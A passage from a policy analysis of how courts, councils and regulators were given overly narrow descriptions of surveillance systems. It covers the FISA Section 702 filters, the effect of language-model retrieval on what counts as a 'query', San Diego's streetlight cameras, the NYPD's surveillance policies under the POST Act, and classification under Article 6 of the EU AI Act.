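In 2011 the ambiguous word was "communication". The NSA collected some Section 702 data "upstream", from the cables that carry internet traffic between networks. The court had understood that the NSA's equipment picked out individual communications to, from or about a target. In May the government disclosed that the equipment often captured bundles of messages. When someone opens a webmail inbox, for example, a single transmission can contain many messages, only one of which concerns the target. The NSA could not separate the messages during collection.

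The agency examined a sample of about 50,000 transmissions by hand at Bates's insistence. Bates concluded from the results that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of wholly domestic communications a year. In October 2011 he ruled that the procedures for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and the court approved stricter ones that November. Bates noted that this was "the third instance in less than three years" in which the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. The earlier two concerned the phone and internet metadata programmes.

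In each case the government eventually reported the problem itself, which is evidence against a settled plan to deceive the court. But the court learned of each problem only after someone inside the government had understood the system and decided to report it. When the government reported the problem with the internet metadata programme, the programme had been running under court orders for about five years.

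### The drug-trafficking criteria

A more recent misunderstanding was about what a statute meant. In April 2024 Congress added the international production, distribution and financing of certain illegal drugs to the threats agencies could gather foreign intelligence on. In September the court approved amended certifications that covered this subject.

The government then asked for a separate certification devoted mainly to drugs, and explained in that case how broadly it read the new words. The relevant passages remain partly redacted, but they include some activities that are linked to drugs because the NSA reasonably believes the intended use will involve producing them. In its March 2025 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court acknowledged that the criteria for seeking drug-related information were "now known to be broader than had been apparent" from the September 2024 papers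 behind its earlier decision.

The court had by then refused, in a decision of 20 February 2025, to approve the drug certification as submitted. It accepted the government's broad reading for choosing targets but found the rules on searching and sharing inadequate. FISA counts information as foreign intelligence if it relates to protecting the country against a listed threat, but information about an American must be necessary for that purpose. The procedures did not expressly tell staff to apply this stricter test when they searched for Americans, or explain how to apply it.

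The court had approved similar procedures for the ordinary certifications in September 2024, and did so again in March 2025. Those certifications were narrower because the information expected from a target also had to concern a foreign government, a terrorist group or another listed subject. The drug certification had no such limit, so the NSA could target any foreigner abroad who was expected to have relevant information, including minor figures in the drug trade with no link to a foreign power. The court expected this to bring in more irrelevant messages involving Americans and more evidence of ordinary crime, so it wanted stronger safeguards.

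Whether a set of safeguards is adequate can therefore depend on how broad the programme is, and in September 2024 the court did not know the programme's full breadth. The mistake probably did little harm, because the limit on subjects still applied. Nothing in the March opinion suggests that the government lied. It had relied on new statutory language without explaining how it interpreted that language, and the court learned of the interpretation from a different application. The judge then ordered the government and two amici, outside lawyers appointed to assist the court, to address what the interpretation meant for the ordinary certifications.

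### The FBI's filter

The same opinion deals with a search tool at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Agents may search raw Section 702 data, meaning messages that nobody has yet screened under the minimisation rules. To search for an American, an agent must first write down the specific facts that make the search likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, and a supervisor or lawyer must usually approve it. The FBI must record the search term, and the Justice Department reviews the search afterwards.

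The tool was called an "advanced filter function". An agent could use a menu or search bar to choose an FBI case number or a targeted account, and the system listed the "participants", the people who had communicated with the target. If the agent used the menu, the system also showed how many times each participant appeared. The agent could select a participant and read that person's messages.

According to the Justice Department's eventual analysis, selecting a participant from the list made the system search the raw data again, with that person's account as the search term. An agent who selected an American had therefore run a query about an American, though it probably felt like sorting an inbox by sender.

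The Justice Department's overseers learned of the participants filter in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal-policy group that wants a warrant requirement for such searches. The court knew of the filter by 17 September, when it approved the amended certifications. It ordered the government to report whether the filter ran queries and, if so, whether agents had met the requirements. On 7 February 2025 the department confirmed that the filter ran queries rather than just sorting earlier results. The FBI deactivated it at the department's direction, and in a letter of 10 March the government promised to notify the court before turning it back on and to explain how the FBI would comply.

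The number of improper searches made with the tool was unknown. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the department had no access to historical data that would show whether the queries were compliant, and that it was still asking the FBI what records might exist. The Brennan Center states that the FBI did not count, track or audit queries about Americans made this way, or record reasons and obtain approvals for them.

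The FBI had a tool with a modest name and apparently did not apply the query rules to it. The opinion does not record anyone telling the court that the tool only sorted results, so this case differs from the alert-list affair, in which the government described a process incorrectly. If the tool's developers and lawyers honestly thought of it as a filter, they had no reason to mention it in an application about queries.

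Other tools raised similar doubts. An FBI function that automatically marked certain items with alerts may have run queries, and the bureau switched off the last active type of alert in October 2024. An NSA system automatically searched Section 702 data using identifiers that analysts had selected under a presidential order, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly. The government told the court in December 2024 that NSA policy made these searches compliant in practice. The information it gave did not fully persuade the judge, who ordered a further explanation by 1 May 2025.

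### The compliance gains

The court approved the ordinary certifications in March 2025 despite these problems, partly because the FBI seemed to be following the query rules better. Justice Department reviewers had checked 19,364 queries across 17 FBI field divisions and found that 171, or 0.9%, did not meet the standard. Earlier reviews had found failure rates of 1.8%, 4.2% and 1.1%. In one division, though, 46 of 396 queries failed. In a separate review required by the 2024 law, 31 of 4,732 queries about Americans failed.

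Searches for Americans had also fallen, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025, according to FBI figures quoted in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. But Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and a longstanding critic of the programme, wrote to colleagues in June 2026 that searches in the category that includes American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why (Wyden, 2026).

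The Brennan Center argues that the 2024 count and the improved failure rate are both unreliable, because neither includes queries run through the filter. The objection is stronger for the failure rate than for the count, because an audit of recorded queries gives no information about unrecorded ones, which agents ran without having to write down a reason. Agents would have had to run a very large number of searches about Americans through the filter to cancel out the drop in the count. But without records, nobody can calculate the true figure.

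The court also listed failures that did not result from agents' choices. A coding error in a November 2020 software update had stopped an FBI system from deleting some emails and chats. The bureau kept about 72 million items too long, and staff opened 130,514 of them after their deletion date. After the NSA moved to a new compliance-reporting system, its late reports about targets who turned out to be Americans or in the United States rose from 63 over three months to 889 over the next three. Late reports are a problem for a court that depends on them, and it ordered regular updates until the NSA had resolved the delays.

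### The March 2026 ruling

A year later the court considered filters again. Its ruling of 17 March 2026 was still secret on 4 December, so the public account comes from journalists and from people who have read the ruling or been briefed on it.

Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that the court had renewed the programme for another year. One said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times first reported the judge's main finding, that when an analyst narrows the results of a search about a foreign target to one American's messages, the search effectively becomes a query about that American and stricter rules apply. The agencies would reportedly have to re-engineer the tools. Nextgov/FCW had not independently confirmed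 the details reported by the Times.

The government described the ruling more mildly. In unclassified talking points that Nextgov/FCW obtained, officials wrote that the court had found the "proposed approach" for certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problems. The Justice Department chose to appeal, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

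The Brennan Center, drawing on the same newspaper reports and one in the Washington Post, concluded that the FBI had replaced its deactivated filter with a similar one, "seemingly" with the Justice Department's approval, and that violations of the 2024 law were therefore continuing. This may be right, but the talking points are also consistent with an ordinary legal dispute. If the government proposed an approach and the judge rejected it, the court may have known how the tools worked and disagreed with the government about which category they belonged in. Whether anyone misled the court depends on when the agencies started using the tools and what they told the judge beforehand, both of which are presumably in the ruling.

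Congress was then deciding whether to renew Section 702, which was due to expire in April. On 30 April Wyden agreed to support a 45-day extension in return for a letter from the Republican chair and Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Nextgov/FCW, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). In the letter, they asked the administration to finish its declassification review and publish the ruling by 15 May, but the administration did not do so. In early June Wyden told colleagues that the ruling described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and left a classified summary where senators could read it.

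The extension ran out on 12 June, and Section 702 was automatically repealed. Collection continued because a transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on 17 March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government would generally have to apply to the court for each target separately.

Federal law also requires the executive to declassify such an opinion within 180 days, according to Senator Wyden's office. That period ended in mid-September, and Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion had not been published. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, sued for the document, which it called "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive". As of 18 November,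 Congress was still considering whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill.

Protecting intelligence methods is a legitimate reason to redact an opinion about search tools, but a weaker reason to withhold the whole document. The senators' letter allowed for redactions. The government released the March 2025 opinion, including its description of the FBI's filter, 178 days after the court issued it.

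The case for the programme itself does not depend on the filters. Michigan Public (2026) reported that, by the government's count, Section 702 information contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader's office, quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warning that losing Section 702 would increase the risk to US forces. Intelligence officials also argue that requiring a warrant for searches about Americans would slow urgent investigations. These are serious arguments for keeping the programme, and perhaps for keeping searches quick, but they do not explain why a search through a filter should need less justification than the same search through a search box.

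The definition of a query may soon matter more. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal trial court in New York held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to search Section 702 data using a term associated with an American, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. If higher courts or Congress adopt that rule, an operation classed as a query will need a judge's approval in advance, but one classed as sorting may need no approval.

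### Language models and the meaning of "query"

Section 702 defined a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" stored communications that involve Americans. This definition fits a search box well. An analyst types an email address, the system returns the messages that contain it, and the address goes into a log for auditors.

A language model can find a person without any such term. In one common design, software converts every stored message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that messages on similar subjects have similar numbers. It converts the analyst's question the same way, retrieves the closest matches, and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. If an analyst asks which of a foreign target's contacts seems to be short of money, the system might return the messages of one man in Ohio. The analyst would then have much the same material as if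 she had searched for his name, even though she may not have known he existed.

It is unclear whether the analyst has run a query about an American. A government lawyer could argue that the analyst was entitled to read all the target's correspondence and that the model only saved her time. A privacy lawyer could reply that the system singled out one American's messages from a large store, which is the intrusion the rules are meant to control.

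A follow-up question is easier to classify. If the analyst asks what else "he" has written, the software has to identify the account "he" refers to and search for it, much as the FBI's filter did after a click. Under the Justice Department's 2025 analysis, this would probably be a query, even though the log might contain only the pronoun.

An AI agent that plans its own searches might run dozens of them to answer one question, including some for Americans whose names came up along the way. The procedures that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved require the person conducting a query to intend to retrieve foreign intelligence and to have specific facts suggesting that the search will find it. An analyst who gives the agent a question can meet that test for the question itself, but not for searches she does not know about. If a supervisor had to approve every search, the agent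 would lose most of its speed. A single approval for the original question would be quicker, but the supervisor would not know whom the agent was going to search for.

The rules could instead apply to what the software retrieves. A system could record each message it retrieves, check whether an American is involved, and require a justification before showing it. That might leave a better record than the FBI's filter did, but the system would have to identify Americans, which people already find difficult. In one quarterly report the FBI counted 2,275 queries about Americans, while reviewers found 56 queries that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American and 261 wrongly recorded as involving one. Of those 261, 113 were deliberate entries for system updates and tests.

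A broad definition also has a drawback. If every operation that brings an American's messages to the top is a query, an analyst might need approval to have a target's inbox summarised, even though she could read it in full without it. A definition based on typed names would avoid this, but agencies could then escape the query rules by changing the interface. In its March 2026 ruling, as reported, the court leaned towards judging a tool by its effect.

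The published parts of the March 2025 opinion do not mention language models, but they do address automation at a later stage, when the NSA shares Section 702 information. The court ordered the government to promptly report any change to the agency's rule that a human analyst reviews the information before it is shared.

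## Software approved or marketed under a narrower description

Unlike the judges in the surveillance cases, city councils meet in public, can read the contract as well as the application, and can question the staff who prepared both. Even so, San Diego's council approved a network of about 3,000 street cameras in 2016 as part of an energy-saving lighting project. New York City law requires the police department to publish a policy before it uses new surveillance technology, but the department placed several new devices under existing policies for other equipment.

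### San Diego's lighting contract

In late 2016, San Diego's Environmental Services Department asked the city council to approve a purchase from Current, a subsidiary of General Electric (GE), and a loan of about $30.3 million from another GE company to pay for it. In the City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016), the department described the project as refitting about 14,000 outdoor lights with more efficient technology. It expected to save $2.4 million a year on electricity, which together with a rebate would cover the loan. The benefits it listed were better control of the lights, longer-lasting equipment and better-quality light.

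Neither the summary nor the draft ordinance mentions a camera. The closest hint is a statement in the ordinance's preamble, in a paragraph about the loan's terms, that "intelligent systems" on the poles would allow further uses, including traffic control, parking and public safety.

A careful reader could have found more in the rest of the packet. The equipment list included 3,220 "GE Intelligent City Nodes" for almost $8.5 million, more than a quarter of the total, but did not explain what a node was. Near the end, a cost table listed data services called "Surveillance - Genetec App", "Car Image on Demand" and "Gun Shot Detection". The contract was more explicit, offering the city a "Situational Awareness" service with access to photos and video from sensors along public roads and in parking lots, according to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights*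 (2020).

The council approved the deal unanimously on 13 December 2016. The committee and council hearings lasted only a few minutes, and members asked mostly about the interest rate and maintenance, according to Voice of San Diego, a local news organisation. The city did not yet have a surveillance technology ordinance, so the council treated the request as the streetlight loan it appeared to be. Staff had also exempted the project from environmental review, under a category for replacing utility equipment with little or no increase in capacity. The exemption was probably correct on environmental grounds, but it removed another opportunity for someone to ask what the nodes did.

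### What the nodes could do

Each node had cameras, microphones, and temperature and pressure sensors. Every five minutes, its software converted the data they collected into anonymous code. The San Diego City Attorney's Office explained that if a red Subaru drove past, the code would show only that a vehicle of a certain size had passed at a certain time, speed and direction. The city published this data so that anyone could build applications with it.

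The video stayed on the node for five days before the system overwrote it. The cameras could not turn, zoom, read licence plates or recognise faces, and the microphones measured noise levels without capturing speech. The city's planners saw the video as a source of traffic counts, but a detective could use it to see what had happened at thousands of street corners over the previous five days.

The police took well over a year to realise this, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. In August 2018 detectives asked for footage of a downtown killing. By May 2020 the police had used the cameras 322 times, according to *Smart Streetlights* (2022) by the San Diego County Grand Jury, which, like other grand juries in California, also investigates local government. The cases included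 killings, sexual assaults and serious traffic collisions. The City Attorney's Office said police looked at footage only after a crime and did not watch the cameras live.

The footage sometimes helped people whom others had blamed. After one fatal collision, a motorist who had run a red light blamed the other driver, whose wife had died in the crash. The video showed that the other driver was not at fault.

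### Whether anyone hid the cameras

In its 2020 report, the City Attorney's Office answered a question about what the council had been told in 2016. It cited the words "public safety" in the ordinance and the contract's reference to photos and video. Maryland's lawyers had similarly argued, in defending the Baltimore police, that the judge had enough information to ask questions. The argument is stronger in San Diego because the council's papers contained the word "Surveillance", whereas the Baltimore application never named the Hailstorm.

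But readers would connect "public safety" with police footage only if they already knew that a node contains a camera, because the phrase could also refer to brighter streets making people safer. The City Attorney's Office had approved the ordinance's wording in 2016, so it had an interest in finding that wording adequate. The grand jury, which was sympathetic to the cameras, concluded in 2022 that the original purchase was "solely for energy savings".

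At least one council member, Chris Cate, heard about surveillance before the vote. He told Voice of San Diego that the subject came up in a staff briefing, and that staff assured him the police could not get the raw video because another company held it. Another company did hold it, but the police could get it with the city's permission. If Cate remembered the briefing correctly, the staff made a false statement, not just an omission. But he was recalling a conversation from more than two years earlier, and the staff may have believed what they told him.

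Tech Policy Press reported that the city's project director, one of two contacts named on the request to the council, stressed to reporters that the cameras did not currently capture video. That may have been true of their settings at the time, but the contract included a service for retrieving video.

The best evidence against a plan to deceive the council is that the police did not know either. Neither the police nor the fire department helped choose the camera locations, which the planners picked for traffic and parking. It would be odd to hide a police system from the council and not tell the police about it. The staff probably described the part of the project they cared about and gave the rest little thought. They used the familiar label of lighting and described the planned use honestly, but the use then changed.

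GE, meanwhile, was promoting the San Diego project as the world's biggest "Internet of Things" installation, a network of everyday objects fitted with sensors and internet connections. Anyone who compared that claim with the council's summary would have seen that the project involved more than efficient bulbs. At least one local newspaper, La Prensa San Diego, noticed. Its article *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*, written a week after a July council vote on the project, probably in 2017, reported that staff had "discreetly referred to" the camera and microphone units as "sensor nodes". If that date is right, the article described the cameras about a year before detectives first asked for footage.

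### What a fuller description might have changed

The police wrote their own rules for the footage in March 2019, about seven months after they first used it. Under those rules, the police chief decided who could view the video. City officials held a public meeting about the cameras around the same time, more than two years after the council's vote. Erik Caldwell, the city's deputy chief operating officer, conceded to Voice of San Diego that the city could have better informed the public and policymakers about the change.

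Public opposition grew, and the mayor ended routine police use in September 2020. Police with a search warrant could still recover footage by removing a node's SIM card, which disabled the camera. The city kept paying about $2.3 million a year on the loan. It had expected energy savings to cover those payments, but the savings never came because it had not installed all the lights.

The San Diego County Grand Jury urged the city to restart the system. It had found no objective evidence that the police had abused anyone's privacy, since the cameras were fixed, filmed public places and were used only to investigate past crimes. In the City of San Diego's *Proposed City Response to San Diego County Grand Jury Report*, officials disagreed that the police urgently needed the cameras. The grand jury's finding may be a fair judgement of how the police behaved, but it has no bearing on whether the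 council knew what it was buying, since a system that was badly described in the application can still be harmless in use.

In 2022 San Diego's council passed an ordinance requiring review of surveillance technology. The police then asked openly for cameras and licence-plate readers on 500 streetlights, and the council agreed in August 2023 over privacy activists' objections (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023). These were the first tools to go through the new process, according to the City of San Diego (2023), and the council had narrowed the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology a month earlier.

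The 2023 vote suggests that the council might well have approved the 2016 proposal even if it had been described accurately. Cate and another council member, Scott Sherman, said in 2019 that the footage could be useful to the police with the right oversight, although they were disappointed not to have known about it from the start. But the council lost the chance to decide who could see the video, and for what purposes, before the cameras went up.

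In November 2026 the council reversed itself on the newer system, voting 7–0 to suspend the plate readers and 5–2 to reject the policy governing the streetlight cameras (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). The council took up the cameras as well because the contract, worth nearly $12 million, did not allow the city to separate the two. Opponents objected to data sharing, immigration enforcement and police use of the technology. The police had stated the system's purpose openly, so this second shutdown is not another case of understatement.

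But as in 2016, the council had to consider two things in a single package. The 2016 deal combined lights with cameras, and the later contract combined cameras with plate readers. A package makes it harder to refuse one part, and in 2016 it also made one part easier to overlook.

### New York's existing policies

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish a draft "impact and use policy" at least 90 days before it uses a new surveillance technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments before publishing the final version. If the department only enhances a tool it already has, or puts it to a new use, it can attach an addendum to the existing policy. An inspector general in the city's Department of Investigation audits the policies every year.

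Public comment is weaker oversight than a council vote, because the comments go to the police department itself. The category still matters, since it determines whether the public hears about a tool three months before the police start using it. The department is the first to decide which category applies.

In 2023 the NYPD introduced five tools without writing a new policy for any of them. The inspector general examined the department's records on each and compared the policies with the law, section by section. The table draws on the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024).

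| Tool | What it does | Existing policy the NYPD used | Inspector general's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digidog | Robot dog that an officer operates remotely | Situational awareness cameras, with no addendum | Needed its own policy |
| K5 | Autonomous security robot | Situational awareness cameras | Addendum appropriate, but no health and safety information |
| StarChase | Attaches GPS trackers to moving vehicles | GPS tracking devices | Addendum appropriate, but too little on special rules, safety and data sharing |
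| IDEMIA app | Collects and compares fingerprints on a phone | Fingerprint scanners and portable electronic devices | Addendum appropriate, but too little on data retention and access |
| Augmented-reality app | Shows police data about a place when an officer points a phone at it | Portable electronic devices | Addendum appropriate, but too little on data retention and access |

The police department said its 2021 camera policy already covered Digidog, its robot dog. The inspector general disagreed, saying that Digidog had distinct capabilities and should have had its own policy when the police first deployed it in 2021. The models bought in 2023 had further enhancements and needed at least an addendum. Residents looking for the rules on robot dogs would have had to know to check the camera policy.

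San Diego staff gave a new system an old label, while the NYPD used a category broad enough to cover tools it had not yet bought. City & State (2023) reported that the NYPD's camera policy covered several kinds of camera-equipped device, made by different companies and with different capabilities. The inspector general had warned in November 2022 that this kind of grouping could let the department acquire new tools without publishing new policies. The inspector general thought one policy should cover several technologies only if it names each one and they are substantially similar in what they can do and how the police use them.

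The department announced Digidog, K5 and StarChase at a citywide press conference on 11 April 2023, so the evidence does not suggest that it was hiding the robots. The two phone apps did not come up. The department published the first addenda the same day, whereas new policies would have had to appear in draft at least 90 days before use. That June, the Legal Aid Society, which provides free legal help, complained to the inspector general, arguing that the tools were new and that the public should have had a chance to comment.

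The inspector general accepted the department's choice of category for four of the five. The department put both robots under the same camera policy, but only one belonged there, which shows how fine the distinction can be. K5 at least had an addendum that named it. This looks more like a dispute about an unclear boundary than an attempt to mislead, although the department had an obvious interest in the reading that let it publish less.

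Most of the missing information was about rules, safety and data, which an applicant can leave out without understating what a tool does. However, a December 2024 audit found that the department's drone policy did not describe all the capabilities of the drone fleet or give a complete and accurate picture of how the police operated it, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2025). The department accepted all ten recommendations from that audit. It had accepted five of the seven from the earlier report and rejected the other two.

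An agency can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. By the end of 2025, the NYPD had fully implemented 159 of the 275 recommendations the inspector general had made to it on all subjects and had rejected 47, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General* (2026).

### How common the pattern is

These cases show that public bodies, as well as judges, can miss that a description is too narrow, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the understatements that went unnoticed.

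San Diego's cameras became controversial because police found the footage useful and began putting it into criminal cases. If detectives had never learned about the video, the cameras might have counted cars for years, and few people would have asked what the council had understood in 2016. The known cases therefore probably over-represent tools that were later used in contested ways. They also leave out successful reviews. If a board member spots an odd line in a cost table and staff correct the application before the vote, newspapers have no scandal to report.

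For many police tools, there is no application to check. The law-review article *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson, 2021) says that most policing technologies in the United States are not regulated at federal, state or local level. Companies sell products to the police, who use them without much formal oversight. Where a contract exists, officials outside the police may never see it. *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment* (Fidler, 2020) notes that most of these private contracts escape local political control.

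Fidler proposes that city councils or local agencies set rules before the police use a tool. They can consider a whole programme, whereas a court considers only the facts and parties of one case, and they can also regulate dealings with private companies. San Diego's 2016 vote shows the risk of relying on this alone, since the council had the authority, the contract and a public hearing and still missed the cameras. But Fidler has in mind a body that knows it is reviewing surveillance technology. San Diego's council thought it was reviewing streetlights, and a surveillance ordinance helps only if someone recognises that a proposal falls under it.

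The New York audit is closer to a sample than the San Diego case, because the inspector general examined five tools from a single year and found some fault in the paperwork for each. But five tools from one police department are too few to support a general rate, and the inspector general was testing for everything the POST Act requires, most of which has little to do with capability. The department had used the wrong category for one of the five tools.

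To reliably estimate how often applicants understate what their systems can do, a researcher would have to choose past approvals at random and compare each application with the contract and the installed product. This would be slow. In San Diego, it would have meant reading a long packet of loan documents to find one line about surveillance, then finding out what "node" meant. This method would also miss any tool an agency bought without asking for approval.

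## Deciding which category a system belongs in

Before judging a system, a reviewer has to assign it to an authorisation category, based on the applicant's stated purpose, the system's reasonably foreseeable uses or its capability. These tests can put the same equipment in different categories. San Diego's streetlight nodes were part of an energy-saving project by stated purpose but were street cameras by capability. Their foreseeable uses are harder to determine, because even the police were slow to realise that they could use the footage.

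### Purpose, foreseeable use and capability

Product law often starts from the stated purpose because an applicant can state it before anyone has used the system, a reviewer can read it in minutes, and the applicant is held to it afterwards. This approach also avoids regulating every tool that could be put to a sensitive use. A spreadsheet can rank job applicants, but few people would want a regulator to vet every spreadsheet. The weakness is that the applicant writes the description, so an old label or an honest account of the planned use will pass even if the system can do more.

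Under a test of foreseeable use, the reviewer classifies a system by what buyers will probably do with it, whatever the applicant has written. The reviewer can use evidence that the applicant does not control, such as search logs showing that officers elsewhere use a plate-reader network to look for people. But a new system has no customers yet, and a use may seem obvious only after somebody has tried it. Companies can also object, with some justification, that the test holds them responsible for conduct they have forbidden.

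A capability test depends least on how the applicant describes the system. It covers functions that are switched off, and a reviewer with access to the system can check the applicant's claims by trying it. However, developers of general-purpose AI often do not know everything their systems can do, so neither they nor the reviewer may be able to list every capability. What a system can do is also a poor guide to how people will use it, so a test based on capability alone would put many harmless products under heavy rules.

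### Article 6 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by their stated purpose. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk, and an exemption from the second. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explains how the Commission interprets Article 6.

The first route covers regulated products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check for compliance with certain EU safety laws. Medical devices are one example.

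The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised this route in July. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The provider's description of a component therefore does not determine its classification. For example, software that closes a lift's doors is a safety component if a fault could crush somebody, even if the provider calls it a convenience feature.

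The second route covers listed uses. Annex III of the Act names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk, and the list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. According to the European Commission, the "only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. A use still counts as listed if a human makes the final decision. The provider has to make this assessment before the system goes on the market, so there may be no record of actual use to consult.

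A small change in configuration can change which category a system belongs in. The draft gives the example of a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. This only confirms that travellers are who they claim to be, so it is not "remote biometric identification", one of the listed uses. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it counts as remote biometric identification.

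The Commission also tries to stop providers from dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the draft treats them as one system. It treats AI agents that act together the same way. Berkeley shows why such a rule could be useful, because the city evaluated its police programmes separately although they ran on one company's platform.

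### The exemption and its limit for profiling

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system from the second route if the system performs one of four limited tasks. The draft guidelines give examples of each.

| Condition | Example that may qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Ranking the documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
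| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in that work | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Checking completed eligibility decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the particular case |

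A system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt, and there is no separate test of whether it is dangerous. The Commission therefore wants the conditions read narrowly, in light of the Act's requirement that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability, behaviour or movements. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. The draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, which might meet the third condition. But if the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, it is profiling them and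 the exemption does not apply.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons and register the system, and Article 80 lets authorities re-examine the classification later.

This leaves some room for understatement. The Act's examples of preparatory work include indexing, searching and linking, and a vendor could use those words to describe either a modest document search or software that assembles a file on a suspect. The profiling limit is a better safeguard here than the four conditions, because it depends on what the software does with personal data. But the European Commission tells providers to ask whether the system is "intended to be used" to evaluate people, so the answer again depends on the system's intended purpose.

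### How the draft guidelines read a stated purpose

The Act bases a system's intended purpose on the provider's own materials. The European Commission says these should describe the system's functions and leave no ambiguity about its scope. Under the draft, the intended purpose also depends on terms of service and usage policies, with all of the materials read together.

This matters most for general-purpose systems. Under the draft, if the materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeable use and capability therefore help determine a system's intended purpose, even though the Act treats foreseeable misuse as outside that purpose.

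A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its presentation, examples or product positioning promote them. Suppose a company forbids customers to use its assistant for hiring, but its sales video shows the assistant ranking CVs. On the Commission's reading, the video counts, and the assistant is still high-risk despite the exclusion. Any limits have to be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

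Comparing a vendor's documents would catch many old labels that were too narrow, probably including San Diego's, because General Electric's publicity described more than efficient lighting. But the comparison only exposes a company that contradicts itself. It would miss a vendor that describes its product narrowly everywhere, including in its advertising, and a careful lawyer can make the documents agree without changing the software.

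The draft's section on elections is more lenient. Annex III lists systems intended to influence how people vote, and the European Commission says such a system must be directed at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable of it". A recommendation system that shows political content among other things is therefore outside the category. The European Partnership for Democracy, which works on democracy policy in Brussels, points out in *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026) that the draft excludes these systems even though it concedes that they can influence political opinions.

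The two passages do not flatly contradict each other, since the first concerns systems that companies present as suitable for almost anything and the second concerns a single use defined by its aim. But a provider could quote the second whenever a regulator relied on the first. The guidelines would not settle the dispute, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

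### Whether the guidelines are final, and when the rules apply

The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. In September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help site for the Act, still described them as awaiting formal adoption. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter article, gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The Commission does not appear to have adopted it by early December.

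The rules they interpret do not apply yet either. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's original dates from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

One reason was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note updated in October 2026. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were still in development.

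Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date, the high-risk rules do not apply to later units of the same type and model until the design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 regardless. A vendor could start selling a police tool in November 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply, as long as nobody considers its software updates significant. This gives vendors another reason to describe a new capability as a minor improvement.

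### The British workshop on medical AI

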